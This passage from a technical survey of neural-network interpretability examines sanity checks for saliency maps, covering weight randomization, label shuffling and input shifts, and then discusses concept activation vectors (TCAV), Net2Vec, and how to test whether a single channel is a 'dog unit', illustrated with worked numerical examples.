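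To find out how unrelated maps score, they compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. But this baseline applies only to noisy maps, and two unrelated smooth maps could score much higher.

Grad-CAM counts as a method that passed, but it might have failed if judged by SSIM alone. Its SSIM stayed high under randomization, possibly in part because its maps are coarse grids enlarged to the size of the image. In a 5-pixel window where both maps are nearly flat, the variances and the covariance almost vanish, so the constant $c_2$ dominates and the second factor of SSIM is close to 1 whatever the maps show.

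The verdict on integrated gradients depends just as much on the measure. The maps still showed the object after randomization, but their signs had been scrambled. A row of six pixels, four black (0) and two white (1), shows how both can happen. Suppose the network's gradients before and after randomization, multiplied by these pixels, give

$$A=(0,0,0,0,2,-1),\qquad B=(0,0,0,0,-1,2)$$

The rank correlation between the signed maps is −1, because they rank the pixels in opposite order. Between the unsigned maps it is 0.92, because the four black pixels tie for last place in both. Without the black pixels, the unsigned correlation is also −1, so the apparent agreement comes entirely from the image.

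Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, defended integrated gradients, their own method, against an earlier version of these findings. They objected to ignoring the signs of attributions and to counting pixels whose attribution is zero only because they equal the reference image. Integrated gradients passes the numerical test when signs are included, but most people look at a picture of absolute values, which still shows a convincing digit when the network is random.

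### Training on shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained networks until they predicted the shuffled label for over 95% of the training images. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Unlike random weights, their weights came from training, but the networks had not learned what distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

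The integrated gradients maps again differed mainly in their signs, and the digit was still clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) links the visible digit to the method's last step, multiplying by the difference between image and reference. Without this step, maps from a network trained on random labels showed almost no trace of the digit.

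A reviewer's more fundamental objection to this test was that a network that memorises pictures might use the same features as one that classifies them, since the shape of a stroke helps with both. Similar maps would then be correct, so a failure on shuffled labels is harder to interpret than a failure on random weights. The test is also slow to run. According to the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), networks take a long time to fit random labels and often need special training settings to do so.

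### Why an untrained filter outlines objects

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network at all. The two looked strikingly alike. To explain this, they worked out the gradient for a very small network, in which one 3-by-3 filter $w$ passes over the image, a ReLU removes negative values, and the output is the sum over all locations. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

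$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}s_{i+k,\,j+m}\;w_{km}$$

where $s$ is 1 at locations where the filter is on and 0 elsewhere (with the filter's indices reversed if one slides it without flipping). The gradient therefore depends only on which of the nine surrounding locations are on. In a uniform region that pattern is the same everywhere, so the map is flat. It can change only where the image changes.

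The same thing happens in one dimension. Take an arbitrary filter $(-2,-1,2)$ and a row of pixels that steps from dark to bright, with the same brightness continuing on either side:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Filter on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
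| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The map marks the step, although nobody trained the filter to find steps. This filter would not respond to a step from bright to dark, but a layer of many random filters would respond to edges in every direction.

The example explains guided backpropagation better than it explains the plain gradient. Its output adds up the locations, so every signal that travels back to the ReLU is positive, and the two methods give the same map. In a deeper random network, some signals are negative and the two methods give different maps, as Nie and colleagues described.

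A saliency map can look like the output of an edge detector and still be correct. A second reviewer pointed out that a one-layer convolutional network is a kind of edge detector, so a correct explanation of it should show edges. Objects also have edges. If channel 87, the invented "dog unit", responds to the outline of a dog's head, its map should show that outline. We can't tell from looking at the map whether the outline came from the channel or from the photograph, which is why the test changes the weights.

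### Shifting the input without changing the network's behaviour

A network can also change in ways that should leave its map alone. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network of three layers, each with 1,024 neurons, on MNIST digits in which black was 0 and white was 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the offsets of the first layer to compensate. If $m$ is the shift and $w$ a neuron's weights, the new offset is $b_2=b_1-w\cdot m$, so that

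$$w\cdot(x+m)+b_2=w\cdot x+b_1$$

The gradient and every activation in the network are the same as before, and only the numbers that stand for black and white have changed.

Gradient maps and guided backpropagation maps were identical for the two networks. Gradient times input gave different maps because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, which the shift changes. For example, let a neuron have weights $(2,1)$ and offset 0, and let the image have one white pixel and one black pixel, $x=(1,0)$. The activation is 2, and gradient times input assigns $(2,0)$. After the shift, the image is $(0,-1)$ and the offset is 3. The activation is still 2, but the method now assigns $(0,-1)$, so the white pixel's share has fallen from 2 to 0.

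Integrated gradients passed with a black reference image, which shifts with the data. It failed with a reference of zeros, which stood for black before the shift and white after it. Kindermans and colleagues then used a picture, such as a checkerboard, as the shift. The picture appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every reference they tried, even though the network's predictions did not depend on it. They could make a cat appear in an explanation in the same way. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged.

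These failures come from the reference rather than the integration. Adding the checkerboard to the reference as well cancels it out of the difference between image and reference, and the maps agree again. The test shows that multiplying by the input favours pixels far from the colour that zero represents. Many image classifiers first subtract the average colour from each photograph, so gradient times input would give a mid-grey dog almost no weight. Guided backpropagation is insensitive to relevant changes as well as irrelevant ones, so it passes this test but fails the randomization test.

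### When the right answer is the only object in the picture

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the images used in the original experiments could have caused the failures. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit in an MNIST image, and a map for an untrained network may do so too, because the image contains nothing else to highlight. Many ImageNet photographs likewise have one object in the middle. Similar maps for trained and untrained networks could therefore be due to the images rather than a fault in the method.

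They put this in terms of causal inference. The task determines what the trained network learns and also which images the experimenter tests, so it confounds the effect of the network on the map. The remedy is to compare maps task by task and average over the tasks $t$ that could have produced the image $x$:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

where $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained one. Testing only ordinary tasks leaves out most of this sum.

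Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks for which the right map differs from the obvious one. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability one half and trained a network to classify whether the digit was complete. On an intact digit, the guided backpropagation map for this network clearly differed from the map for a random network. In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to classify the addition and another to classify the digit, each to 99% accuracy. On the same image, guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

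The most demanding task paired small ImageNet pictures. One picture came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The label was the class of the picture from the first group, which could be on either side. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. In a pair showing espresso and a baboon, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso and ignored the baboon for the fine-tuned network. For a random network and a pretrained network without fine-tuning, the maps covered both.

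These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned, but they do not show that it distinguishes classes or units within one network. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation leaves out the patches that trained filters ignore, whichever class one starts from. If a network had learned to suppress baboon fur in its lower layers, guided backpropagation could produce the right map just by leaving out the fur. The method could therefore pass Yona and Greenfeld's tests and still fail to tell channel 87 from its neighbours. The experiments also relied on visual comparisons. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

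The network's structure also affects the results. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) repeated the tests on three networks that draw boxes around objects, and found that the outcome depended more on the network than on the saliency method. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, which is where guided backpropagation discards negative signals, so the method behaved like the plain gradient. In another detector, Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern in the guided maps. The pattern raised their SSIM with the original maps even as it moved across the image.

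### What survives when only the top is random

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) begins with two kinds of test that give conflicting rankings of saliency methods. The first took the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images and replaced the 30 patches that each map ranked highest with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the technique behind Achtibat and colleagues' conditional maps, did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomization test had ranked guided backpropagation below all three.

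The blurring test is also biased, as Binder and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say that different replacements give different results. Blurring removes much more from a patch full of edges than from a patch of clear sky. A map that marked edges without using the network would therefore have an advantage over a speckled one. An edge filter would be the natural control.

Their criticisms of the randomization test do not depend on that experiment. One is that noisy maps score well on it. They proved that, among maps whose covariance with the original is not negative, SSIM is lowest for an unrelated map. With a covariance of zero, the second factor in SSIM shrinks to $c_2/(c_2+v_A+v_B)$. For maps that run from 0 to 1, $c_2$ is usually 0.0009, so if both variances are 0.01, the factor is 0.04. A method that returned fresh noise each time would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in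 deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the gradient's good score could come partly from that resemblance.

The other criticism is that randomizing the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact, so a faithful map should not change completely. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, and the lake should stay dark in the map. Binder and colleagues observed this in VGG-16 after randomizing everything above layer 12. Across five random draws, LRP maps still marked the outlines of a fish and left the water behind it dark.

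Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron with new random weights takes input from two groups of activations of equal size, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their theorem, the chance that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong group is at most

$$\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac1{10}\right)\approx3\%$$

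If the weak activations outnumber the strong ones by 100 to 1, the limit rises to 25%, so this is only a tendency.

The effect is stronger in a ResNet because skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. Randomizing one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34 left the class scores highly correlated with their original values and barely changed the LRP map. A large change in the map would have misrepresented how little the network had changed. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

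### Smooth and Efficient versions

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test. One option is to randomize layers from the input up, so that trained lower layers cannot pass their features on. They compared this with randomizing from the output down on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to chance after one layer was randomized in either order, but the maps changed faster when randomization began at the input. Guided backpropagation maps, which had seemed almost unaffected by randomizing from the output down, changed substantially.

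Like SmoothGrad, their Smooth version reduces noise by averaging the maps for noisy copies of the image, here 50, before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. Speckle that differs from copy to copy cancels out, so it no longer lowers the similarity. As Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, the scores of gradient-based methods worsened the most, while those of guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this kind of noise accounts for only a small part of the differences between methods.

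The Efficient version drops the comparison between two maps altogether. It sorts the values of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy $\xi=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The score is the relative rise in entropy when all the weights become random:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map for the random network. If 90% of the original map's pixels fall in one bin and 10% in another, its entropy is 0.33. If randomization spreads them evenly over four bins, the entropy is 1.39 and the score is 3.3. The reasoning is that a random network has nothing definite to explain, so its map should be less orderly.

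With this score, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original ranking. But a histogram doesn't record where values are in the map. If randomization moved the bright region from the dog to the lawn without changing its values, the Efficient score would be zero, the same as for an unchanged map. A map of pure noise should come last. It scored lower than under the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP scored slightly lower still.

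Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistent each test was under small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In all 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, at least one new version beat the original, though once by only 0.001. The scores ran from 0.52 to 0.74. None of the three versions can reliably decide between two methods with similar results, and they recommend using several kinds of test together. The maps from all the saliency methods they tried changed to some degree under randomization, so every method passed the yes-or-no form of the test.

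### What a pass or a failure establishes

If randomizing every weight that a saliency map's target depends on leaves the map unchanged, the map cannot be evidence of what those weights encode. It may still mark the right object, as in Yona and Greenfeld's MNIST example, but not because of the network's training. An unchanged map is weaker evidence against the method when only some layers were randomized, because the remaining trained layers may justify much of the map.

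Passing the test shows only that some part of the map depends on the weights. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls this necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Noise passes, and so does Grad-CAM, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it highlighted a strip of the image that their network could not use.

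Researchers still infer more from the test than it shows. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a new kind of vision transformer and reports low Pearson and rank correlations between its maps before and after cascading randomization. The paper takes this as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The low correlations show that the maps depend on the weights, but maps that highlight the wrong regions could depend on them just as much.

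A method can also be designed to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the classes at each pixel and keeps the pixel in the map only if it counts more for the chosen class than for the others. This removed the leftover outline of a digit from gradient-times-input maps. But when the weights are random, the class that a pixel counts most for is largely arbitrary, so the remaining pixels will tend to be scattered whether or not the comparison improves the map of a trained network.

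### Running the test on a hidden unit

The usual top-down procedure needs changing when the target is a unit such as channel 87. A channel's activation depends only on its own weights and on the layers below. If the channel is in layer $l$, and $\theta_m$ stands for the weights of layer $m$, then

$$\frac{\partial a_u}{\partial\theta_m}=0\qquad\text{for every }m>l$$

Randomizing the layers above layer $l$ changes neither the activation nor any map traced back from it. A researcher who randomized layers from the class scores down would see a similarity of exactly 1 at every step until reaching layer $l$, and might wrongly conclude that the saliency method had failed. Hedström and colleagues confirmed this with LRP maps of an intermediate layer, which were disrupted by randomizing the network's first layer but not its last.

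The experimenter should instead start at the unit and make two separate comparisons:

1. Draw new random weights for channel 87 alone, keep the trained layers below it, and trace the map again from the same location.
2. Randomize the layers below as well, either from the first layer upwards or all at once.

In both cases, the trace should start from the sum that enters the channel's ReLU, because a randomized channel may output zero at that location.

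Suppose the signed correlation with the original map is 0.8 after the first change and 0.05 after the second. The map then depends mostly on the training of the layers below, and a channel with arbitrary weights would have given much the same map, so it is poor evidence that channel 87 in particular is a dog unit. If the correlation is instead near zero after the first change, the map depends on the channel's own weights, unless noise lowered the correlation. To rule out noise, one can compute the original map twice, averaging over a different set of noisy copies each time, and check that the two versions agree closely.

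Pixels outside the unit's receptive field are also zero in both maps, like the black pixels in the six-pixel example, so including them would inflate an unsigned rank correlation. The comparison should include only the pixels that can influence the unit, and should cover several random draws and many photographs.

Randomizing weights is uninformative for some maps. Channel 87's enlarged activation map directly records the channel's responses, so it changes whenever they do. Randomizing the layers above the channel changes maps that run from a class score through it, such as Achtibat and colleagues' conditional maps, but this change reflects how the network uses the channel rather than what the channel detects. Neither shuffling labels nor ROAR can test a single channel's map, because both retrain the network, which replaces the channel.

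## Concept activation vectors and the caption experiment

Saliency maps and masks show which part of a photograph matters, but the reader has to decide whether that part counts as "striped" or "dog". With TCAV, a researcher starts from a concept such as stripes, supplies example images of it, and gets one number for how consistently the concept raises the score of a class like "zebra".

### From example images to a score

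Kim and colleagues begin with two sets of images, one showing the concept and one chosen at random, and record a single layer's activations for each image. If the layer is convolutional, they flatten all its activation maps into one vector. A layer the size of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer would give 43,264 numbers per image.

They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. The activation vectors whose weighted sum equals the threshold form a flat boundary, and the weights form a vector perpendicular to it, pointing towards the concept's side. This vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV).

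In an invented layer with two units, three striped images have activations (5, 3), (6, 4) and (4, 5), and three random images have (1, 2), (0, 1) and (2, 0). One of the simplest ways to get a CAV is to subtract the average of the random images from the average of the striped ones. This gives (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) after scaling to length 1. Multiplying each image's activations by these weights and adding the results gives 5.8 to 7.2 for the striped images and 0.6 to 2.0 for the random ones, so the direction separates the two groups.

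The next step asks what a small move in that direction does to the class score. For an image $x$ of class $k$ with activations $f_l(x)$ in layer $l$, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

$$S(x)=\nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v$$

where $h_{l,k}$ is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the class score, and $v$ is the CAV. Here are five invented zebra photographs:

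| Photograph | Derivatives of the zebra score | Sensitivity to "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| C | (1, 2) | 2.0 |
| D | (−2, 1) | −1.0 |
| E | (3, −1) | 1.8 |

The TCAV score is the fraction of sensitivities that are positive, here four out of five, or 0.8. It does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the zebra score. Photograph B counts as much as photograph A, although its sensitivity is eleven times smaller.

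The derivatives differ between photographs because the layers above contain ReLUs, which are on for some images and off for others. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that if nothing non-linear follows the layer, every image has the same derivatives. The score is then exactly 0 or 1, so they leave such layers out.

### Vectors from random images

A classifier will also find a boundary between two sets of random photographs. In the invented layer, such a boundary might yield the vector (1, 0). The sensitivities of the five zebra photographs would then be 2, 1, 1, −2 and 3, which gives a score of 0.8, the same as for "striped". Swapping the two random sets reverses the vector to (−1, 0) and changes the score to 0.2. Scores for meaningless vectors can therefore be high or low, but they average about 0.5.

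Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, with a stricter cut-off to allow for multiple tests. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the test ruled out "dotted" as a concept for zebras in a layer where it had scored high. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs for each concept and compare their scores with those of vectors trained on pairs of random sets, so they don't have to assume an average of 0.5.

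The test is fairly easy to pass. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean has a standard error of about 0.0045, so a mean of 0.52 would be highly significant. The test also reuses the same concept images in every run, so it doesn't measure how the scores would change with a different set of striped images. Both the concept vectors and the random ones come from the trained network, so the test can't measure how much of a score depends on training.

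The classifier can also contrast a concept with related concepts instead of random photographs. Many of the published results use these relative CAVs, for which the classifier separates, for example, striped images from dotted and meshed ones. This makes the comparison finer, but a high TCAV score now means that the zebra score rises as the activations become more like stripes than like dots or mesh. With relative CAVs, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, and that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

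### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

None of those results can be checked against a known right answer. To get one, Kim and colleagues built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. At a noise level of 0%, the caption always named the right class. At 30%, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced it in three images out of ten. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level, and tested them on images without captions. If a network had learned to use the captions and ignore the rest of the image, its accuracy should fall sharply.

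The experiment used one CAV for the picture, made from images of the class, and one for the caption, made from captioned images whose other pixels had been shuffled. For cabs, all four networks had high accuracy without captions and high TCAV scores for the picture. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, as one would expect if unreliable captions make a network rely more on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture rose too.

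This is good evidence that TCAV can track a real change in what a network uses, though accuracy is only an approximate ground truth. High accuracy without captions shows that the network can classify the picture, but it might still rely on the caption when there is one. Cab photographs captioned "cucumber" would have tested this directly. Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because the networks were trained on captioned images and might do badly on any image without a caption. The agreement is also only between trends across a few networks, since accuracy and the share of positive derivatives are on different scales.

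In the second half of the experiment, 50 crowd workers saw saliency maps from only the 0% and 100% noise networks from the first half. The maps were made with either integrated gradients or SmoothGrad. Each worker did six tasks on a single network, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task, they saw four images with their maps and rated, on ten-point scales, how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

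The workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of their mistakes were consistent. For cabs at 0% noise, they rated the caption as more important, although the picture actually was. Whenever one type of map conveyed the right answer, the other type did not. Workers were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

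The 52% for saliency and the near-perfect results for TCAV are not directly comparable. Workers judged the saliency maps without seeing any TCAV scores, while Kim and colleagues compared the TCAV scores with the ground truth themselves. A TCAV score also summarises a whole class, whereas each worker judged from four images. The maps might have contained the right answer in a form that people could not read. One test would be to compute the share of each map that falls on the caption and check whether it follows accuracy as the TCAV scores do. Another would be to show people the TCAV scores.

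Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did show people TCAV scores. Their 200 participants judged classifiers of dog breeds, some of which relied on an irrelevant signal added to the training images. Half the design told participants about possible signals of this kind and the other half did not. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

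| Explanation | Told, normal classifier | Told, faulty classifier | Not told, normal classifier | Not told, faulty classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had TCAV scores and knew about the signals rejected the faulty classifier. This supports TCAV less strongly than it appears to, because ratings of the normal and faulty classifiers differed by one point whether participants used TCAV or SmoothGrad. TCAV users rated both classifiers lower than SmoothGrad users did, which put the faulty one below the midpoint.

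TCAV depends on the researcher knowing what to look for. In tests on networks that estimate age from hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues found that TCAV could reveal a network's reliance on a hospital tag or a pattern of stripes if the researcher tested that concept. It struggled to reveal reliance on a blurred background even when that concept was tested. If the tested concepts did not include the spurious signal a network relied on, its scores looked like those of a normal network.

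### A fitted direction and a single channel

A unit is one axis of a layer's activation space, so the same procedure can be applied to it by using that axis in place of the fitted CAV. For channel 87, the invented "dog unit", the vector has equal weights at all of the channel's locations and zeros everywhere else. The directional derivative is then the sum of the class score's derivatives over the channel's map. This sum has the same sign as the channel's weight in Grad-CAM, so the channel's "TCAV score" for poodles is the share of poodle photographs in which that weight is positive.

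No dog images enter that calculation, so a high share would not show that channel 87 responds to dogs. To connect the channel to the concept, a researcher needs to compare how well channel 87 and a fitted combination of all the layer's channels separate dog photographs from others. If channel 87 does nearly as well as the combination, the label "dog" is reasonable. If the combination does much better, the layer contains information about dogs that channel 87 lacks.

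Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, made this comparison on a large scale. They used Broden, a collection of over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, mainly to study AlexNet. In their segmentation test, a channel counts as "on" wherever its activation is in the top 0.5% of its values over the whole dataset. They chose the channel whose "on" region best overlapped each concept in the training images, then measured its IoU on separate validation images. The competing combination marks a location according to

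$$M(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf 1[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big)$$

where $A_k$ is the map of channel $k$, $T_k$ is its threshold, $w_k$ is a weight learned for the concept, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Locations above one half count as the concept. In a second test they averaged each map and trained a classifier to say whether the concept was anywhere in the image. The combination did at least as well as the single channel for most concepts:

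| Layer of AlexNet | Segmentation (% of concepts) | Classification (% of concepts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6 | 87.8 |
| 2 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| 4 | 82.3 | 87.9 |
| 5 | 75.7 | 88.1 |

A single channel is a combination in which all the other weights are zero, so a combination could do worse than a single channel only if it was poorly trained. Consistent with this, the losses mostly involved concepts with very few example images or, in segmentation, objects that covered less than 1% of the image. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than the number of wins. In segmentation, combinations did two to four times as well as single channels in networks trained with labels, and five to six times as well in networks trained without them.

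Some of that gain may come from the fixed threshold. If a channel is on at 0.5% of locations and a concept covers 2% of them, their IoU is at most 0.25, even when the channel is on only within the concept. A combination can join the regions of many channels and avoid this limit. This might be partly why segmenting colours, which often cover large areas, took 128 channels of the fifth layer to reach the best performance, while objects took 16 and parts of objects only 8.

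The classification test has no such limit, but the way it chooses a single channel is questionable. Fong and Vedaldi picked the channel with the largest weight in the full combination and retrained a classifier on it alone, although another channel might have been more accurate by itself. For most kinds of concept, accuracy stopped improving at about 50 channels.

The results for "dog" are directly relevant to claims like the one about channel 87. On many dog photographs, the best single channel for dogs had an IoU of zero, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. The learned combination gave informative outlines even for dog photographs on which it scored near its lowest. Individual channels also helped represent several concepts. Channel 66 of the fifth layer, for example, responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

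Single channels still give some guidance. In the fifth layer, for 82% of the concepts, the channels that individually overlapped best with the concept also tended to get larger positive weights. The later paper *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) compares its own concept vectors with three baselines, which use a single channel, a combination of 16 channels and a combination of all channels.

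Net2Vec gives each channel one weight for the whole image, whereas an ordinary CAV has a separate weight for every location, which makes it harder to compare with a channel. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs on images with stripes only on one side and found that the weights for the other side were close to zero, so a CAV can represent "stripes on the left". A researcher who wants to compare channel 87 with a "dog" CAV should first average each channel's map over its locations, so that the CAV doesn't benefit from where dogs usually appear in the images.

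### Other images, another vector

The choice of example images can change a CAV almost completely. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained CAVs for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, once with images from the ADE20k dataset and once with images from the Pascal dataset. The cosine similarity between the two CAVs for each concept averaged 0.078, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. For "rock" it was −0.024, although both vectors separated rocks from other things well within their own dataset.

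In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, many directions can separate the same two sets of images, and these directions need not be close to each other. This undermines the idea that a CAV is the only direction for its concept in the network. A low similarity between channel 87 and a "dog" CAV would be weak evidence that the channel doesn't respond to dogs, since two "dog" CAVs might be just as dissimilar.

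The images without the concept matter as much as those with it. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, analyse the simple CAV from the two-unit example, for which

$$v=\bar a_{\text{concept}}-\bar a_{\text{other}}$$

where each $\bar a$ is an average of activations. Replacing the other images moves the second average, and the CAV moves by the same amount. Yet researchers often choose these images rather arbitrarily.

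Nicolson and colleagues encountered this problem with a network that detects melanoma. For medical concepts such as "regular vascular structures", classifiers trained against random skin images were only 50–65% accurate. Training against images that experts had marked as lacking the structure raised accuracy to 60–75%. However, the CAVs for regular and irregular vascular structures then resembled each other more than they resembled those of most other concepts, probably because both were trained against the same images without the structure. The researchers concluded that neither approach gave TCAV scores worth interpreting.

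A CAV can also pick up a second concept that tends to occur with the first. Nicolson and colleagues generated images of coloured shapes and trained a network to recognise, among other things, striped triangles. When every colour was equally common for every shape, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for that class. When they made triangles the only shapes that could be red, "red" also had a high score, although the class did not depend on colour and the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles.

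They take the score for "red" to be misleading. Perfect accuracy shows that the network did not need red, but red may still have had an effect. Everything red in that dataset was a triangle, so the network could have treated red as extra evidence for a triangle. Testing it on red squares with stripes would have settled whether it did. The score alone cannot show whether the network used red or whether red was only correlated with triangles. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the general problem as a concept's score absorbing the contribution of every concept correlated with it.

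TCAV can also give conflicting results for different layers. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score in one layer and lower it in the next. This can happen because a direction in one layer may have no exact equivalent in the next. With a ReLU, for example, adding 1 to an input of 3 adds 1 to the output, but adding 1 to an input of −3 changes nothing, so no single step after the ReLU matches the step before it for all images. Complete disagreement between layers was rare, at 2% of the combinations of class and concept tested in an ImageNet classifier, but partial disagreement was fairly common. *E-TCAV* (2026) still lists disagreement between layers among TCAV's main problems.

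Someone could also exploit this dependence. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that subtle changes to the concept images can make a relevant concept look irrelevant, or the reverse. Anyone who relies on a TCAV score therefore needs to know where the concept images came from.

### Why more random images may not steady the score

Even when the concept images are fixed and well chosen, the random images vary from run to run. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the CAV falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. The variance of each image's sensitivity falls in the same way, but in most of their experiments the variance of the TCAV score levelled off as $N$ grew.

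The two-unit example shows how this can happen. Suppose that, as $N$ grows, the CAV converges to (0.71, 0.71) instead of (0.8, 0.6). Photographs A, C and E keep clearly positive sensitivities, and D keeps a negative one. B, with derivatives (1, −1), has a sensitivity of zero at this limit. Small variations in the CAV make B's sensitivity positive or negative, so the TCAV score keeps switching between 0.8 and 0.6 however small those variations become.

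In general, the sensitivity is approximately normally distributed for large $N$, with a variance of $V(x)/N$ around its limit $S_\infty(x)$. The chance that an image counts as positive is therefore about

$$P\big(S_N(x)>0\big)\approx\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{N}{V(x)}}\;S_\infty(x)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $S_\infty(x)$ is zero, the chance stays at one half for every $N$. If it is merely small, the flipping does stop eventually, but perhaps only at a much larger $N$ than anyone would use. Wenkmann and Garreau tested values from 10 to 300, so some of the plateaus they saw could be slow declines. The border in question lies between positive and negative sensitivity, not between classes, and the network may be quite certain that photograph B shows a zebra.

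They propose dividing the available random images among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Photograph B would then count as about half, giving a score near 0.7, which describes its position better than 0.6 or 0.8. *α-TCAV* (2026) also traces the problem to the all-or-nothing count, but argues that averaging takes more computation and gives underconfident scores. The underconfidence is plausible because smaller random sets give noisier CAVs, so more images switch between being counted and not counted, which pulls the average towards 0.5.

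Channel 87's axis doesn't depend on which random images a researcher draws, so when the channel is compared with a "dog" CAV, all the uncertainty from the example images comes from the CAV. A researcher should therefore refit the CAV with new random images and with dog photographs from a second source. They should conclude that the layer separates dogs better than the channel does only if the CAV outperforms the channel on held-out photographs by more than the spread between the refitted CAVs.

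## Scoring units against labelled concepts

TCAV starts with a concept and looks for a matching direction in a layer. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead starts with a single unit and searches a long list of labelled concepts for the best match. Each unit gets the name of that concept and a score for the match, so researchers can count how many units in a network match something people have a word for.

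### From an activation map to a label

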